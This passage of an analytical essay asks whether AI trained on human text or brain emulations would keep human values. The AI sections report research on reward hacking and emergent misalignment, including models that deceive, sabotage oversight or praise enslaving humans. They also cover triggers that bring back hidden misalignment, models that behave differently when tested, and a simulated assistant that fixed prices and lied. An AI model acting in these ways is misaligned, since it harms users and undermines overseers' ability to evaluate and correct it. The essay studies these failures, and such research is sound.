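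Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. This requires some understanding of psychology. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, explains why with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. By the end of pretraining, it can write as a huge range of characters, both kind and cruel.

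In post-training, developers turn this model into an assistant by adjusting it so that its answers are closer to the ones they prefer. In one common method, people first choose the better of two answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. Typically, if two answers score 2 and 0, it predicts that people will choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

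A model can learn that repetition gets dull, or that a false friendship is worth less than a real one, without anyone stating it, if such values affect what people write and choose. Muehlhauser and Helm thought learning values from examples would be unsafe, but in 2012 there was little to test this on.

### Does a model that knows our values solve the problem?

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had suggested. They had often described a problem of "value identification", which means finding a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough for a machine to use. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, you wish for your mother to be far from a burning building but leave out that you want her to be safe, and a genie throws her out of it.

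Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 doesn't make this sort of mistake. It usually does what people mean, and it's about as good as an ordinary person at telling which of several outcomes is bad. Anyone can read its answers, so developers could in principle use it as the function they were looking for. Barnett claimed that writers at MIRI had expected two hard problems, specifying human values and making an AI pursue them, and that the first was well on its way to being solved. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

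If he is right, the specification premise loses most of the support it gets from the complexity of human values. That complexity would show only that programmers shouldn't write the values out by hand, which hardly anyone now proposes to do.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the difficulty is getting human values into an AI's preferences, not just its predictions. The two sides also disagreed about what MIRI's older writings had meant.

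Some participants put the dispute in terms of bits of information. If GPT-4 already encodes what is good, a very short program that queries it can specify human values. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, but that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another participant said the relevant quantity is the complexity of the goal given the AI's model of the world.

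Suppose an AI has a billion concepts, one of which accurately represents what people value. Describing that concept from scratch might take many millions of bits, but picking it out of the billion takes only about 30, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. So the complexity premise could be true and the designers' job could still be small. But the billion concepts also include "what people approve of when they see it" and "what people say is good", which are just as easy to pick out. Getting even one of the 30 bits wrong selects a different concept.

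A defender of MIRI's position argued that training is likely to give an AI the wrong values. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, the defender said, because an AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about other things, and training will correct it. But an AI can predict the movements of stars perfectly well without caring about human welfare. Another commenter replied that developers decide what training penalises, so they can penalise bad conduct too. The defender answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might believe that pleasing its trainers would serve that goal. It would then behave well throughout training, and training would not correct the goal.

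This last point is a good one, but it describes a possibility, and only experiments can show how often it happens. One participant asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. A commenter named Max H answered that he would readily accept that a brain emulation had preferences, but that current AI systems work too differently from brains for him to assume the same of them. We therefore have better evidence for preferences in emulations, because we know that the original person cared about things, and a copy of the same mechanism presumably would too.

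Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thought that current models do care about people's preferences and that the worry was always whether more powerful models would do so robustly. By "robustly" he meant that they would not also care about competing things, would generalise correctly to new situations, and would hold up under much stronger optimisation.

### Optimising a learned score

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested a mild version of that last condition in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't ask people to judge millions of answers, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, and scored those answers with the large model. The large model's scores rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept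 rising.

One of their methods generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest learned score. They found that the gain in true score was roughly *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks when the method picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 24 million would lose the whole gain.

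Larger reward models and more preference data made the peak higher. This suggests that better learning allows harder optimisation, though it doesn't remove the limit. The experiment also compared one model with another, using a large reward model in place of people. People's real preferences are less consistent than the model's, so the peak for human values could come sooner.

The modern counterpart is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a model that OpenAI had trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of malicious behaviour, but it had become more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight. Gao's experiment measured how much answers to one kind of request worsened, while this later result shows that training on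 a flawed score can also change how a model behaves elsewhere.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already been through safety training and trained them further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. The models then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't occur when the code was secure, or when the training data framed the insecure code as educational.

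Wang and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than training on absurdly wrong advice. Copies trained on correct answers didn't show the effect.

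In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four smaller models that anyone can download. They trained each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same subjects, at most 0.42% were.

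Marks and colleagues explain this as a change in which character the model plays. Each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, and training makes the model favour characters who would have given that answer. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at one in a million. A malicious programmer adds an unrequested security hole to half of all programs, while a decent one does so once in a thousand. Each example with an unrequested hole then multiplies the odds of malice by 500, so after three examples they are 125 to one in favour. If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the odds don't change.

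This explains the educational control. But real models are much harder to move than the calculation suggests. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with right ones, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the normal model misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. When Vetter and colleagues similarly turned up a feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared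 with 35% after harmful training.

### Has the model acquired an evil character?

That evidence is strong, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think it has misled people. They took 822 questions that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully and measured how similar each was to the harmful training questions, based on the activity it caused in the model before the harmful training. After that training, the model gave more malicious answers to the more similar questions. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between a question's distance from the training questions and the malice of the answer averaged −0.73. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, so the correlation for single questions would be weaker.

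If training had just switched the model to an evil character, the researchers argue, it should have been about equally evil everywhere. Models they instructed to act evil showed almost no such pattern on average, with a correlation of −0.08. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the average makes the contrast look clearer than it is.

Their other experiments are harder to explain by a single evil character. Rewriting the same harmful content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half. They also removed patterns of activity linked to misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the pattern they had found in that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. But when they removed from it the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%, so the two models had not learned the same thing.

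A rival explanation is forgetting. Further training of any kind may overwrite the good behaviour that a model learned last, so it goes back to habits from pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers that users had voted down caused broad misalignment, but so did the most popular answers, though to a lesser degree. The effect of the popular answers is hard to explain by the model taking on a villainous character, because nothing about them obviously suggests one.

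They also compared misaligned models with versions that had only been through pretraining. The two tended to give worse answers to the same questions, but the correlation was around 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Forgetting also doesn't explain why training on secure code did no harm in the original experiment. Wang and colleagues got the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had much less to forget.

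Experiments that trained models on human writing have had conflicting results. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The forum posts used by Zhang and colleagues were already questions and answers, which may be why they had an effect. If so, a model can be trained on many texts about cruelty without becoming misaligned, and examples of how an assistant responds affect it much more.

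### A gap, a wrong balance or a change of character

According to the argument for emulations, a designed mind would fail by having nearly all of human value but lacking one component. Emergent misalignment looks quite different. If training on insecure code had removed one component, it would presumably have been something like concern for software security, and the models would have written insecure code but otherwise behaved as before.

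The way misalignment reverses is also evidence against deletion. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and almost all of its misaligned answers disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. A hundred or so snippets of secure code can't teach a model from scratch why it shouldn't recommend bank robbery, so whatever had produced the good answers must still have been there. Some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't quite returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

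Over-optimisation looks more like a wrong balance. A reward model that overrates long answers still favours true ones, but it gives length too much weight. Emergent misalignment is closer to a change of character, if "character" means a set of learned behaviours that appear more in some contexts than in others. Li and colleagues' results rule out the simpler explanation that one evil personality takes over everywhere.

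The models in these experiments learned a great deal about human values and about people who violate them. The experiments show that most failures found so far occur because training sometimes leads a model to draw on what it learned about the violators, not because the model lacks a component of human values. They don't show that language models have every component. Researchers test for failures they have thought of, and the specification premise is about components that nobody has thought of, so a model that lacked one would pass every test in these experiments.

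That isn't reassuring in itself, because a mind that had taken on a villain's aims might build something worse than an empty universe or the worthless future that a mind without boredom would build. But a malicious assistant is easier to notice than a slightly incomplete one, and seems easier to correct. An emulation would start with the character of one known person rather than those of many villains. This is a real advantage if that person is decent, although decent people can also behave very badly in the wrong circumstances.

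### Developers' own evidence from 2026

Developers' evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues report that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text improves the finished assistant's behaviour, and that adding descriptions of malign AI worsens it. Developers can therefore pass on dispositions through stories and examples, much as parents do. In August, Anthropic described a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. This result is encouraging for failures that somebody has already identified.

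But a fix may work less well than it seems to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data in with the bad, training on good behaviour afterwards, and changing the training requests to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. Each could make a model pass the standard tests, but the same broad misalignment came back when something in the prompt acted as a trigger. The triggers were sometimes hard to predict, so testers can't try them all. This also makes Wang and colleagues' quick reversal weaker evidence, because it might have hidden some of the misalignment.

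Products and simulations also show failures. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* recounts that xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a short time, and admits that shaping a model's character is still more of an art than a science. Marks and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. This looks like a wrong balance between values, since the model had been told to maximise one thing. The model presumably knew that price-fixing is wrong, and a rule against it fits in a sentence, so the complexity of human values is an unlikely explanation. The case fits Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett better, because it suggests that a model can understand a value and still not act on it.

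### Is an AI trained on human text human-derived?

The conclusion that only human-derived minds keep human values depends on which minds count as human-derived. Marks and colleagues make the best case for including language models. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. The developers probably didn't train for either behavior. Researchers have also found that models internally represent the assistant with many of the same features they use for people in stories, and that this representation is close to those of characters who are helpful human professionals.

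However, assistants also learn from examples that aren't human, such as fictional robots and older chatbots. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, an idea it can only have got from stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic also wants its assistants to have traits that few people have, such as being comfortable with modification or shutdown.

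Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of the system the character accounts for. On one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. On another, the model has its own aims and plays the assistant only to achieve them. If so, the assistant's human-like values would be little evidence of what the system would do with more power.

A commenter on Barnett's essay, hairyfigment, suggested distinguishing a person from a predictor of people by imagining that each had much greater mental abilities. The person might work their inconsistent desires into a coherent set of preferences, while a language model would get better at predicting what such a person would say without automatically wanting the same things. This assumes that prediction remains the model's basic activity after post-training, which is part of what people disagree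 about.

How we classify these systems affects the wording of the conclusion more than its practical advice:

| | If text-trained AI keeps human values | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It counts as human-derived | "Only human-derived minds" may be true, but is no reason to prefer scanning to training | Being human-derived is not enough, so emulations need some further advantage |
| It does not count | "Only human-derived minds" is false | "Only human-derived minds" may be true, and favours emulations if they do better |

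In the left-hand column, the argument gives no reason to prefer emulations, whichever word we choose. Wyeth's version, which allows an upload to be implicit in a trained system, fits the first row. To show that scanning is better, someone has to identify something that a brain contains but human writing doesn't reveal. There may well be such things. For example, people rarely write about why they never tire of breathing, and a motive that nobody has put into words might leave only faint traces in a billion documents. A good enough scan would copy it. A model might also infer it from what people do in stories, but no experiment here tests which components are lost when a model learns from writing.

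### What behaviour can't reveal about extreme optimisation

The models in all of these experiments had ordinary amounts of power. Asking a model what it would do as ruler of the world tests only its answers, which might be good because it was trained on many good answers. Gao's curve illustrates the problem with extrapolating. In the example above, someone who tested the method with up to 100 answers would have seen the true score rise every time, and could easily have concluded that more selection was always better.

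Models can also behave very differently in situations that seem almost the same. Li and colleagues added a few random characters or word fragments to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 different ways that hardly changed the meaning. In four deliberately misaligned models, the average malice of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Well-behaved models have a similar weakness. Other researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-nonsense that make these models comply with harmful requests.

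Marks and colleagues think such strings exploit a bug in how the model plays the assistant, without making the character itself more willing to do harm. That may be right, and the distinction matters for understanding the character. But it would make little difference to people living under a very powerful AI, which might search so many plans that it found the equivalent of one of these strings by itself.

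A model may also recognise when it is being tested. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the note when it could infer that it was being evaluated. The note was harmless, but the result shows that a model can learn to behave differently for testers.

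Looking inside models may eventually help detect misalignment that behavioural tests miss. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data that was 5% bad, the behavioural test showed no misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was already more active. They had found that feature by starting from known misbehaviour, and they don't know how well the method would work for a kind that nobody has seen.

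## Simulations of nervous systems and what copying preserves

Behavioural tests would be no more conclusive for an emulation than for a trained AI, so the case for trusting an emulation depends on it running the same mechanism as a real person. That case is stronger the more of the mechanism the emulation copies. Nobody can check this for a human brain yet, but researchers have modelled all or part of the nervous systems of several animals.

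### What a scan would have to record

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, and if they push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a pulse. The pulse affects other neurons through junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice.

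An emulation needs more than this map. It needs the strength of each synapse, whether the synapse excites or inhibits, and each neuron's type, because neurons with different mixtures of ion channels (the pores that let electric current through) respond differently to the same input. Some signals bypass the synapses, such as neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread through the brain and change how distant neurons behave. Learning alters synapses and, more slowly, the activity of genes. The brain also receives hormones and sensations from a body.

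Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap arranges such details on a scale of eleven levels:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mental functions, as in a conventional AI program |
| 2–3 | Brain regions, then populations of neurons, and their connections |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, with synapses that change |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6–7 | Concentrations of chemicals, then of proteins, and the activity of genes |
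| 8–11 | Protein complexes, single molecules and finally quantum effects |

Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. A couple suspected some details from levels 8 and 9 would matter too. The roadmap also distinguishes emulating a generic human brain from emulating a particular person's. A generic emulation might have ordinary human drives but none of the loyalties and convictions someone acquires over a lifetime.

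### A fly that tastes sugar but never gets hungry

The fruit fly's brain is small enough to model whole. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using a connectome with about 50 million synapses. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many neurons. Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. In the model, a resting neuron fires if signals reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once. The researchers took every biological constant from earlier work except the strength per synapse, which they set themselves.

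They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Sugar makes a hungry fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats through. In the model, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, that neuron fired in only one of 100 runs. The connectome therefore held enough information to reproduce this response without training.

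Of the 164 predictions that the team could check against real flies, 91% were correct, but this figure slightly overstates the model's skill. In the largest test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and four did. The model was right about 95% of the types, but a rule that always predicted no movement would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. On the remaining predictions the model was right 84% of the time, which is still impressive with one adjustable number. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had considered attractive would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

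The model's failures are more relevant to values. It predicted that Usnea neurons have no effect on feeding, but real flies respond less to sugar when these neurons are silenced. Shiu and colleagues suspected that the neurons work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they suppressed a neuropeptide-synthesis gene in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

The model also has no internal state. In a living fly, hunger acts largely by changing how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons respond, but in the simulation an experimenter sets that response. The model reproduces a hungry fly's response to sugar but not what makes the fly want sugar at some times and not at others. If flies have anything like values, hunger is surely one of the best candidates.

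A simulated body would help only if it included the processes that produce drives such as hunger. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) write in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* that detailed mechanical models of the fly's body now make it possible to consider modelling the whole animal. But a mechanical body needs no food, so attaching one to a simulated brain would not produce hunger unless someone also modelled digestion and its signals to the brain.

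### The same wiring, with a signal reversed

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They knew the wiring, but not the 734 numbers that describe how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between any two types. They chose these numbers by training the model to track motion in film clips, and repeated the process until they had 50 models.

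The training included no recordings from real neurons, yet the model neurons behaved much like real ones. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to brightening or to dimming, and the models' median prediction was right for all of them.

Although all the models had the same wiring, they differed in the behavior of a type of neuron called T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in one group of models, but it responded to downward motion in a second group and had no preferred direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the models with the reversed neuron did only about 0.4% worse than the correct ones. In the reversed models, two types of neuron that feed into T4c had also swapped their responses to brightening and dimming. The program that read the motion from each model's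 activity had presumably learned to interpret the reversed signal, since the researchers trained it together with the model.

A reversed motion signal does no harm if everything that uses it is reversed too. But if engineers used training to fill in what a scanner had missed in a human brain, and judged the result by how well it performed, some signals might end up reversed in the same way. If one of them marked experiences as pleasant or unpleasant, the copy could be as skilled as the person it was copied from and still seek out what that person avoided.

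Work on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* also shows how much a wiring diagram can leave unexplained. The animal has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete diagram since 1986. In 2021, researchers published a colour-coded map of its cell types that let them identify individual neurons in whole-brain recordings. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that they found no correlation between such recordings and the wiring diagram. Two newer preprints from Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton begin to reconcile the recordings with the diagram. Jihong Bai, who was not involved, commented that "we weren't entirely wrong" about the importance of synapses. Shiu and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to signals that travel outside synapses, which their own model also omits.

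Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much someone would have to measure to remove the ambiguity that wiring alone leaves. They used one artificial network as a stand-in for a brain. They gave a second network the same wiring but not the properties of the individual neurons, and trained it to match the activity of a few neurons in the first. The second network could then predict the activity of the first network's other neurons well above chance, but it could not do this without the wiring. The number of neurons they had to record depended on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not on the size of the network.

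This is encouraging, because nobody is going to record every neuron in a human brain. The fly models are a small-scale example. Measuring which direction T4c prefers is enough to pick out the models that also have the right responses in the two cell types that feed into it. Researchers have begun to combine wiring and recordings in mammals too. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) describes a dataset with both for nearly 12,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. In Ito, Haufler and colleagues' *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026), a model of that region with about 67,000 neurons was trained on brief recordings of responses to moving stripes, and its predictions generalised to natural scenes.

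Values might be harder to recover this way than vision, because recordings capture only the brain activity that occurs while they are being made. A volunteer who spends a month in a laboratory may never have to choose between a friend and a principle, so the recordings would reveal little about whatever circuits are involved in that choice. Researchers cannot make new recordings from a brain preserved after death.

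### Twenty million lobster circuits

Very different circuits can also produce the same activity. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) modelled a circuit in the lobster's nervous system that makes three kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order. The model had three neurons and seven synapses. Combining five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths of each synapse in every possible way gave 20,250,000 circuits (5⁶ × 6⁴).

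They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst of firing lasts. Of the model circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the natural range on every feature. In these circuits, six of the seven synapses could have any strength the researchers tried, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a similar result in another set of model circuits, where seven of 15 settings spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

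A brain scan would still need some accuracy, because 97.8% of the combinations failed. A strong synapse in one place usually works only if something elsewhere balances it. If a scanner made large errors separately at each synapse, they would tend to upset that balance. Filling gaps with typical values from other people's brains might upset it too, because each brain could be balanced in its own way. The remaining synapse could also vary very little, and its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the simulations included strengths up to 100. Wentworth's toy model of value was similarly tolerant of changes in some directions and sensitive to them in others.

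Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, measured how well rhythmic neural circuits withstand random errors. They built 100 models that all produced a normal rhythm, then changed either the synapses or the neurons' own electrical properties by random percentages. In all 100, changing the neurons' properties disrupted the rhythm more easily than changing the synapses did. This makes emulation harder, because electron microscopy shows synapses much more clearly than it shows the ion channels that give neurons their electrical properties. The models also differed in how much change they could withstand, even though they had behaved alike beforehand.

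These findings are compatible with the work on wiring. If many settings give the same rhythm, researchers can't tell which settings a circuit has by recording the rhythm, and someone who knows only some of the settings can't be sure what the circuit will do.

They give advocates of emulation some reassurance, because a copy needs only settings that lead to the same choices as the original's, and there may be a vast number of those. A few misread synapses would then matter no more than the small changes in a person's brain from one week to the next. But like Fournier's circuits, two brains that usually agree might respond differently to an unusual disturbance, such as running as software with a great deal of power.

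### Where the motives come from

In the lobster models, errors are equal if they have the same effect on the rhythm. For a person, it may matter a great deal which part of the brain the errors are in. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, by Steven Byrnes, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. On his account, the cortex (the folded outer layer) runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm and comes to hold most of what a person knows. Innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and the desire for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, small regions deep in the brain. Signals from these regions work roughly like rewards and punishments, and shape what the cortex learns to pursue.

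If Byrnes is right, the two parts pose very different modelling problems. Researchers who understood one patch of cortex would understand much of the rest. But the steering regions would contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that specialist laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years at that rate.

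If engineers copied a woman's cortex perfectly but replaced the deeper regions of her brain with generic ones, the copy would remember her children and could probably still do her job. It might say that it loved them, because the cortex would contain decades of her habits and beliefs about what matters to her. But the mechanism that had made their company rewarding would be missing. As the copy went on learning, its rewards would come from the generic regions, and it might gradually lose interest in the children.

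The fly model has a skill but no drive, and doctors have seen patients' motives change after small changes deep in the brain. Still, the division may be less sharp than Byrnes suggests. People also hold values that no innate drive specifies, such as devotion to a particular religion or a theory of justice. These values presumably depend heavily on the cortex, so an accurate copy of the hypothalamus and brainstem would not be enough to preserve them either.

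Thousands of separate steering mechanisms are weak evidence for the complexity premise, because many of them might serve the same few goals or just control breathing and body temperature.

### Capable parts without the motives

In the LessWrong discussion of 2010, one commenter expected emulation to be relatively all-or-nothing, so that a copy good enough to work would also have roughly the right motives. Some critics of emulation research believe nearly the opposite. Their argument goes like this:

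1. A brain has many features to copy, from fast electrical signals to slow changes in gene activity, and some are much harder to copy than others.
2. For years before anyone can emulate a whole person, researchers will therefore be able to emulate parts of a brain.
3. Some of those parts, such as the cortex's way of learning, could make an AI much more capable without giving it human values.
4. AI developers will use them, so the research is likely to produce dangerous designed minds before it produces a trustworthy emulation.

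The commenter's claim doesn't refute this argument, because researchers could build a useful program from an incomplete emulation even if a complete one would have the right motives.

The way researchers deal with gaps in their knowledge makes the third step more plausible. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model until it performed well, and a team with an incomplete human scan would be tempted to do the same, because it's much easier to measure whether a program is useful than whether it thinks like the person scanned. The result might match her for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, because it learns from experience by an artificial rule instead of hers. More training could make it more useful without making it any more like her.

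A practical brain emulation has to leave things out, which requires learning what matters to the brain's operation. Critics worry about this sort of knowledge because AI developers could use it. In principle, a team could copy a brain without learning anything useful to them, by recording everything and simulating it in full detail, but in practice this seems hopeless. Byrnes points out that even the fastest computers can't run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time if they have to simulate each transistor.

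A single secretive project could also withhold its partial results until it has a complete emulation. It would need to keep a large staff quiet for many years, and rivals might learn a lot just from hearing that some method had worked.

Byrnes has a more promising reply. He shares the worry about research that aims at complete emulations, but thinks mapping the wiring of whole brains would do more good than harm. Small studies have already examined patches of cortex in detail, so he expects a complete map to tell AI developers little that they couldn't learn without it. It would reveal much more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where each group of neurons is different. Understanding human compassion would help in building a compassionate AI but isn't necessary for building a capable one. Research that stopped halfway might therefore leave people knowing more about motives than about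 intelligence.

This plan would also allow a middle option between emulations and fully designed minds, in which an AI has a designed intellect and social drives modelled on the human brain. Critics doubt that understanding these drives would be enough to make such an AI safe, because the AI might lose them as it became more intelligent. A map of the whole brain would also include the cortex, and nobody can be sure how much AI developers would learn from it.

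Recent AI progress has made part of the objection less pressing. Developers have built very capable systems with little help from neuroscience, and a crude emulation that knew what a person knows but couldn't learn would add little to today's language models. The remaining worry is about the parts that would let an AI work out things nobody has worked out before, if brains do this in a way that AI systems don't already.

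The fly models support the critics' view that ability can exist without motive. One has taste but no hunger, and the other detects motion but has no reason to approach or avoid anything. However, the researchers never tried to include motives, so this shows only that partial copies can work without them. It doesn't show that a team trying to copy everything would capture motives last.

### What "by default" requires

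Advocates of emulation say that a copy would have human values by default. This is true in the sense that nobody would need to list the values, provided the copy contained whatever mechanism produces them and that mechanism worked as it did in the original.

People building an emulation would still have to decide which features of the brain to include. They might leave out neuropeptides without realizing it, much as someone designing a mind might leave out boredom. The missing feature should be easier to find in an emulation, because biologists can look for it in animals and tissue samples, and experiments can refute an incomplete model's predictions, as happened with Usnea. Engineers may also be able to compare the copy with its living original, whereas someone designing a mind has no finished example of the right values to check it against.

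The share of a person's brain that a scan gets right is a poor measure of how well it preserves her values. A copy could be colour-blind, clumsy and bad at arithmetic and still care about everything she cared about. It could also reproduce 99.9% of her neurons perfectly but lose her kindness, if the errors fell in the few small groups of neurons that made her kind. Engineers can't devise a better measure until they know which parts of the brain her values depend on.

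## Studies of value change in living people

Medical cases offer some clues about which parts those are, because a drug or an injury sometimes changes what a patient cares about. Psychologists have also questioned healthy people repeatedly over many years to see whether their values last.

### Drugs that make one desire much stronger

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. These drugs also act on pathways involved in reward, and *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links this to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour in some patients.

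*Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compared 613 Spanish patients with 179 people without the disease. On a screening questionnaire, 12.7% of the patients and 1.6% of the others had an impulse control disorder. Agonists increased the risk among the patients, and higher doses increased it more. Doctors chose who got which dose, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Patients with the disorders were also more likely to have had such problems before, so in some cases the drug may have strengthened an existing tendency.

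The effect seems to be at least partly reversible. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, patients taking agonists had higher rates of every compulsive behaviour than patients who had never taken them, and higher rates of most than patients who had stopped. *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose usually helps.

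Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found rates from 2.6% to 34.8% in the studies they reviewed. The PRISM survey found a rate of about 45%, but it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication.

Patients can have these disorders without losing their intelligence. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, excluded anyone with dementia from their study of the disorders. But it's debatable whether the patients' values have changed. A man who gambles away his savings may still love his family and wish he could stop, and if so, he would reject the gambling on reflection. The surveys count behaviour, so they can't distinguish him from someone who now thinks gambling is the best thing in life.

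In either case, one desire has become much stronger than the rest, but nothing has been deleted. A compulsive gambler may give nothing to some of the things he values, even though wrong weights looked fairly harmless in the model with ten components of value.

### Losing concern for other people

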